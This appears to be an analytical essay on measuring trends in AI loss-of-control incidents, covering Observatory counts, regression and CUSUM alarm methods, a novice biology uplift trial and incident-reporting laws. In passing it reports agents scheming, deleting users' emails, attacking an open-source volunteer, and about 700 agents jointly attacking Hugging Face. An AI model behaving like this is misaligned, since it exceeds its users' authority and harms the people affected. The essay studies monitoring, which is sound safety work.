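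Agent use can grow much faster than general discussion of AI. Suppose the number of AI users rose 1.3-fold, the same growth as in negative posts, while the share of users running agents rose from 2% to 7.5%. Agent use would then have grown 4.9-fold, which would explain the whole rise in incidents even if agents misbehaved no more often than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no count of the interactions in which an agent could have schemed but did not. They list wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, alongside more capable models and a greater tendency to scheme.

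Their Poisson regression has the same gap. With only the day number as a predictor, the estimated growth in incidents was about 47% a month. After the researchers added the daily numbers of screened reports and negative posts, the estimate fell to roughly 27% a month. This adjustment may be too large, because more misbehavior by agents would lead to more posts about it, or too small, because neither number measures agent use. Allowing for overdispersion raised the p-value for the adjusted trend from less than one in a billion to 0.006, so the evidence for the trend is good but much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

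### Steady growth or a jump

Comparing the first and last months can show that reports rose, but not whether they rose steadily or in a single jump. The midpoints of the two periods are 120 days apart, so steady growth with a doubling every 52 days would produce the 4.9-fold rise. A single jump in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, could produce the same two totals.

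The 88 days between the two periods provide some evidence. Subtracting both months from the total leaves 314 incidents in between, which falls about halfway between the predictions:

| Period | Actual incidents | Steady doubling every 52 days | Flat until 5 February, then a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Oct to 12 Nov | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 13 Nov to 8 Feb | 314 | 416 | 210 |
| 9 Feb to 12 Mar | 319 | 319 | 319 |

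The researchers estimate that the variance of the daily counts is 1.8 times their mean. On that estimate, the actual figure is a little over two standard errors from the steady-growth prediction and about three from the other, so neither simple account fits well. At least two other accounts fit all three totals exactly. Incidents could have doubled about every 85 days and also jumped 1.8-fold on 5 February, or growth could have sped up smoothly, from about 1.8-fold over the first 60 days to 2.8-fold over the next 60.

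The daily counts can help decide between these accounts. With $t$ as the day and $\tau$ as the release date, an analyst could fit

$$\log E[N_t] = a + gt + c\,I(t>\tau)$$

where $g$ is the steady growth rate and $c$ measures the jump. Because the release date is known in advance, an ordinary test of $c$ is valid, provided it allows for overdispersion and for similar counts on neighboring days.

The clearest difference should appear in the two weeks on either side of the release. With steady growth, we would expect about 97 incidents before and 117 after, a rise of 21%. With slower growth and a 1.8-fold jump, we would expect about 61 before and 126 after, roughly double. Chance would typically shift the ratio of after to before by about 20%, which is small enough to tell the two patterns apart.

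A jump is harder to distinguish from accelerating growth, because the steepest part of the curve can look like a jump if the statistical model assumes constant growth. Repeating the test with false release dates, such as 5 January or 20 February, would help tell them apart. If jumps also appear at those dates, the February result is probably due to assuming the wrong growth curve. People also take time to adopt a new AI model, so even a true threshold could appear as a climb over several weeks.

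### New models and new agent software

Even a convincing jump in early February would not show that greater capability caused it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several model releases, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, GPT-5.2-Codex in December, four models in February and GPT-5.4 in March. A break at almost any time other than January would therefore fall close to a release.

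Agent software also changed over the same months. OpenClaw, which the researchers date to November 2025, is open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, for example by managing email. The deleted emails and the attack on the matplotlib volunteer both involved OpenClaw. A model in an ordinary chat window cannot delete an inbox, however capable it is. If many people connected existing models to OpenClaw in late January or February, incidents would jump without the models becoming more capable.

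Sometimes the two changes arrived together. Claude Opus 4.6 was released alongside Agent Teams, a feature that lets several agents work together, so the release date alone cannot separate the model's effect from the feature's.

Comparisons within the same weeks are more useful. Some OpenClaw users would have switched to the new model at once, while others kept the old one. If the new model's capability raised the risk, incidents per run should be higher among those who switched. If the software raised the risk, incidents per run should be higher among people using OpenClaw than among people using the same model in a more limited tool. Users who switch early may take more risks, so following the same users before and after they switch would be better.

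The February releases offer another check, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro about two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. If better models caused the rise, reports about Google's agents should increase later than reports about Anthropic's and OpenAI's, whereas publicity should increase reports about all three companies' agents at about the same time. Claude recorded the models named or shown in each post, so the researchers could separate the reports by company. But a new model attracts more users, so reports about it would rise even if it were no more dangerous than the old one. The researchers would need the number of runs to tell whether greater use or greater danger caused the increase.

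### The fall and the second rise

News coverage in August 2026 focused on July, when the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents, almost twice as many as in June. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary in Daily News, reports 306 incidents in July, an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June. These figures agree with the rounded ones in other reports.

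| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls the July figure a record. July may have been the highest calendar month, since the 319 incidents in the earlier peak were split between February and March. But July's daily average was no higher than during that peak, so incidents had returned to the March level rather than risen to a new one.

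According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which discusses a chart from The Guardian, the monthly count peaked in March and fell over the next few months before rising again. The counts for April and May are less clear. Daily News reports a total of 1,664 incidents tracked by August, while Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 in 2026 alone. If Eastern Eye is right, there could have been many more incidents in the spring.

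These later counts provide an out-of-sample test of both simple accounts of the earlier rise. If incidents had kept doubling every 52 days, there would have been about 1,300 in June and 2,000 in July, more than six times the actual July count. If they had jumped permanently to about 10 a day, there would have been 299 in June and 309 in July. That is almost exactly right for July but nearly twice the actual June count. An analyst who had seen only the March and July counts could easily have concluded that crossing a threshold in February had permanently raised the rate.

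The correlation again depends on where the record starts. Frontier capability rose fairly steadily, so the date can serve as a proxy for it. The correlation (*r*) between the midpoint of each period and its daily average is 0.67 across all five periods, but -0.33 across the last three. Five uneven periods are too few for either figure to mean much, but the fall in June is too large to be chance. Capability did not fall, so even if more capability always leads to more incidents, that cannot by itself explain the fall. Agent use, reporting, safeguards or the Observatory's method must also have changed.

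The two baselines would help narrow this down if the researchers extended them to July. If screened reports also halved between March and June, people were probably posting less about the subject. If screened reports held steady while incidents halved, either the agents were behaving better or the posts contained weaker evidence.

The comparison is valid only if the Observatory kept its search terms, scoring model and cutoff the same. Its search list names particular products, including OpenClaw under its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. A fixed list would gradually miss more posts that mention only newer products, while updating the list could make the count jump that month. Rescoring old and new posts with the same model would rule out a change in the scoring model as a cause of any difference between them.

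Publicity could explain part of the July rise. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă* reports that about 700 AI agents collaborated that month in an attack on Hugging Face, a software repository. The attack began in a test, so it should not count under the Observatory's rules, but news of it may have encouraged people to post about their own agents. Daily counts for July would show whether the rise began before or after the news broke.

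These incidents barely show up in other databases. The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for more than 300 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their record. An agent that deletes a developer's files rarely makes the news, so the incident count in a database built from news articles could stay flat while such cases multiplied.

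### Relating incidents directly to capability

The regression in *Scheming in the wild* relates incidents to the date, not to any capability measure. Replacing the date with the best available model's score would add little, because the two rise together. A direct test needs a separate count for each model. With $N_{mt}$ as the incidents involving model $m$ in month $t$, and $U_{mt}$ as the number of times people ran it as an agent, a suitable regression would be

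$$\log E[N_{mt}] = \log U_{mt} + \alpha_t + \delta_{d(m)} + bC_m + c(C_m-\tau)_+$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability score, $\alpha_t$ controls for anything that affects reports about all models in the same month, such as publicity after a well-known attack, and $\delta_{d(m)}$ controls for lasting differences between developers, such as stricter safety training. The regression compares stronger and weaker models from the same developer in the same month, and $c$ shows whether the relationship changes above a capability of $\tau$. The analyst would run the regression separately for each agent tool to keep the effect of software out of the result.

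Even when the number of runs is known, comparing two models takes many incidents. Suppose an older model has 100 incidents in 20 million runs and a newer one has 40 in 5 million. Their rates are 5 and 8 incidents per million runs. If the counts are as overdispersed as the Observatory's data, that difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so 140 incidents would not quite be enough to tell whether the newer model is more dangerous.

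The Observatory can supply part of $N_{mt}$, since many posts name the model or show it in a screenshot. Developers have the best data on $U_{mt}$ for models that run on their own servers, but nobody counts the runs of open models on people's own computers. Two models are enough to estimate a difference in risk, but finding a threshold would require several models on each side of it, all in use during the same months.

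## Reading a flat record and watching for a rise

A regression can find a threshold only if some of the models in the data have already crossed it. Some of the harms that worry researchers most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, have few or no confirmed cases. An analyst then has to decide how much reassurance a flat record provides, and how to notice quickly if harm starts to rise.

### What a flat record rules out

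A flat record is evidence against a threshold within the range of capability it covers, provided the rise in harm would have been large enough to notice. No statistical method can use the record to locate any threshold above that range, because the data would look the same wherever the threshold was.

Any estimate of the danger ahead depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that there is no threshold and spreads the other 50% evenly over thresholds between 0 and 20. Harm then stays flat as capability rises from 0 to 12, which rules out a threshold below 12. By Bayes' rule, the chance that no threshold exists rises to 71%, but the chance of a threshold between 12 and 13 also rises, from 2.5% to 3.6%. If the analyst had spread the 50% between 0 and 100 instead, that chance would now be 0.5%.

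### No events in *n* trials

A record with no harmful events does not show that the risk is zero, even for the systems it covers. If harm has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

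If a developer runs an agent 300 times and sees no harmful action, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a million runs by customers would produce 10,000 harmful actions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a harmful action.

The limit is too low if the trials are not independent. If the 300 runs were ten repeats of 30 tasks, and each task gave the same result every time, the developer would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of about 10%. Mixing models causes a similar problem. If 200 of the runs used an older model, only 100 apply to the new one, and its limit is 3%.

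The rule also works for periods of time. Ten years without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 events a year, or about one every three years.

### A laboratory trial with novices

An experiment can also give a flat result. Human uplift studies measure how AI changes people's performance, usually in a randomised trial (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The largest such trial in a biology laboratory tested whether AI helps beginners with work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence.

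Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

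Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The result is imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected when they planned the trial. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

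To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, so AI may have helped in ways that the low completion rates didn't show. The researchers did the pooled analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely for those models and users.

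Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities. The trial would supply a single point on a plot of uplift against capability, which cannot show a slope, let alone a threshold. It therefore provides little evidence about later models.

### Why later models might help more

The implications of the flat result for later models depend on why so few people succeeded. If they mainly lacked hands-on skill, improved written advice might not help much, but if bad advice was the main barrier, success could rise sharply once models stopped making the relevant mistakes.

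In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans presented evidence in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice mattered. They reexamined the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list, a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, and participants' notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method.

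That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, for a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, one improvement in the models' advice could plausibly have produced a large increase. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

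No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Other studies found larger effects than Hong and colleagues did, but measured different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. These results suggest that AI helps more with planning than with carrying out laboratory work, but they do not show that uplift has risen since mid-2025.

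### An alarm for monthly counts

For harms that already occur regularly, an analyst can set an alarm in advance. Suppose a database records an average of 5 incidents a month, and the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the analyst sets the alarm at 12 or more incidents in a month, chance alone will trigger it about once every 15 years.

If the true rate doubles to 10, each month has a 30% chance of reaching 12. The average wait is 1/0.30, or about 3.3 months, with an 11% chance of waiting more than six. Waiting for the correlation to change would take much longer, since *r* was still negative in the invented record after harm had tripled.

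The weakness of this alarm is that it treats each month separately. Counts of 9, 8 and 11 in successive months would be good evidence of a rise, but none of them reaches 12. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from month to month:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + N_t - k)$$

Here $N_t$ is the month's count and $k$ is a value between the normal rate and the rate the analyst wants to detect. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long quiet period doesn't cancel out a later rise. For a change from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ in Poisson counts, the best choice is

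$$k = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0)}$$

For a change from 5 to 10, this is 7.2, which the analyst can round to 7. If the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches 6, false alarms are about as rare as before. Monthly counts of 9, 8 and 11 bring the total to 2, 3 and 7, so the alarm goes off in the third month.

| True monthly rate | Average wait, alarm at 12 in one month | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
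| 5 (no change) | 183 months | 182 months |
| 8 | 8.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 15 | 1.2 months | 1.3 months |

CUSUM helps most with modest, lasting increases. It has no advantage when harm triples, because a single month is then usually enough to trigger either alarm.

Both alarms will go off too often if the analyst sets the baseline too low. If the normal rate is really 6 a month instead of 5, an alarm set at 12 will go off falsely about once in 50 months. A mistake of that size is easy to make, because an estimate from one year of data has a standard error of about 0.65. Even if the baseline of 5 is right, false alarms will come about once in 32 months if the counts are as overdispersed as the Loss of Control Observatory's daily data, with a variance 1.8 times the mean. The analyst can raise the limit, but real increases will then take longer to detect.

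Growth in use can also set off the alarm even when the harm rate has not changed. If exposure doubles, the expected count doubles to 10. An analyst with a usable exposure estimate can avoid most of these alarms by scaling both the baseline and $k$ in proportion to exposure.

### The delay from late reports

The waits in the table assume that every incident enters the database by the end of the month. Suppose instead that only 40% do, and the rest arrive over the next three months. When the true rate doubles to 10, the analyst sees about 4 incidents at the end of the month, fewer than the normal final count of 5. An alarm set at 12 incidents would take about 90 years to go off if it used these early counts.

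One solution is to wait three months until each count is complete, which raises the average delay in detecting a doubling from 3.3 months to 6.3. Another is to compare early counts with earlier months' early counts, which average 2. An alarm set at 7 would then go off falsely about once in 220 months. But when the rate doubles, the early count averages only 4, and the alarm takes 9 months on average. Waiting for complete counts therefore detects a doubling sooner, because the early counts include so few incidents.

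Early counts are better for detecting a much larger rise. If the true rate jumps to 30 a month, the early count averages 12, and the alarm almost always goes off in the first month. An analyst can run both checks, with slightly higher limits so that together they don't produce too many false alarms.

### Acting on incidents or on evaluations

A developer or regulator can wait for incidents before requiring stronger safeguards, or decide in advance to require them when a model passes a particular capability evaluation. Incidents are evidence of actual harm, while evaluations can give warning before anyone is hurt.

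The laboratory trial shows how an evaluation can give a false alarm. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the trial, access to o3 and other leading models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. A rule based on the troubleshooting test alone would have required stronger safeguards, even though the trial found no large benefit to novices. Such safeguards can make models refuse legitimate scientific questions.

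Waiting for incidents also means that all the harm between the start of a rise and the alarm has already happened, and new safeguards may take months to build. During the eight-week trial alone, developers launched four new frontier models. A rule that requires 12 incidents before raising an alarm is useless for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

A simple calculation shows when acting early is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the capability really leads to harm, $D$ the delay in months before incidents would trigger action, $H$ the monthly harm that safeguards would prevent, and $C$ the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Acting on the evaluation has the lower expected cost if

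$$qDH > (1-q)C$$

With $q = 0.2$ and the 6.3-month delay from the example, early action is worthwhile if a month of preventable harm is greater than about 63% of the cost of the unnecessary safeguards. For a mass-casualty attack, $H$ is so large that early action can be justified even when $q$ is small. For a harm such as an occasional deleted file, waiting for better evidence is more reasonable.

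The calculation also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can still tighten the safeguards. That argument does not apply to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with cheaper benchmark tests for each new model in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so running one for every release is impractical. METR also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. A developer could start building them when a model beats experts on a benchmark, then switch them on when a trial finds a large enough effect on people.

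Everyone involved should agree on what counts as a large enough uplift before the results arrive, so that nobody can change the threshold to fit the results. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. That would raise success from 6.6% to about 22%, and a trial of the same size would detect it more than 73% of the time. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it helps in deciding how much a trial result should matter.

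Trials can also underestimate the risk. Participants may not learn to use the models well in eight weeks, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for help with their experiments. Determined attackers might put in more effort, so a flat trial result is a poor reason to remove existing safeguards.

### What reporting laws would supply

New reporting laws could provide faster and more complete counts than news coverage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires a report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier model developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

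The European Commission's draft report form would be particularly useful for these analyses because it has fields for the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected, and for the product's software version. An analyst could use the dates to estimate the reporting lag and the version to link the incident to a model's capability score. But the form does not define the dates precisely, so one company might give the end date as the day it fixed the fault and another as the day the harm stopped.

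These laws will provide little data on harms that are individually minor but serious in total. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that SB 53 assesses incidents one at a time. Some of its thresholds are also very high, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Events that large would probably not appear in the record for years. By the rule of three, three years without one would still be compatible with a rate of one a year.

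Most of the triggers also apply only after harm has happened. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox. They argue for similar early reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but not see what that person does next.

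The duties that Sidhu and colleagues describe would give an analyst the number of serious incidents companies reported, but none would give the number of sessions or agent runs those incidents came from. An alarm based on these counts could therefore go off simply because more people were using AI.

European financial regulation comes closer to supplying a denominator. Under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, one test for a major incident is whether it affected more than 10% of users. A firm can apply that test only if it knows how many users it has. An AI reporting form could include a field for the total number of users or agent runs.

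Some AI developers already publish rates voluntarily. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found a severe potential for disempowerment, meaning a loss of the user's own judgment or control, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Unlike incident reports, the analysis has a denominator, but it is a single study rather than a regular series. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on common categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then report any unusual increase above a baseline. The baselines would need far more data than today's incident records contain, and developers hold most of that data.
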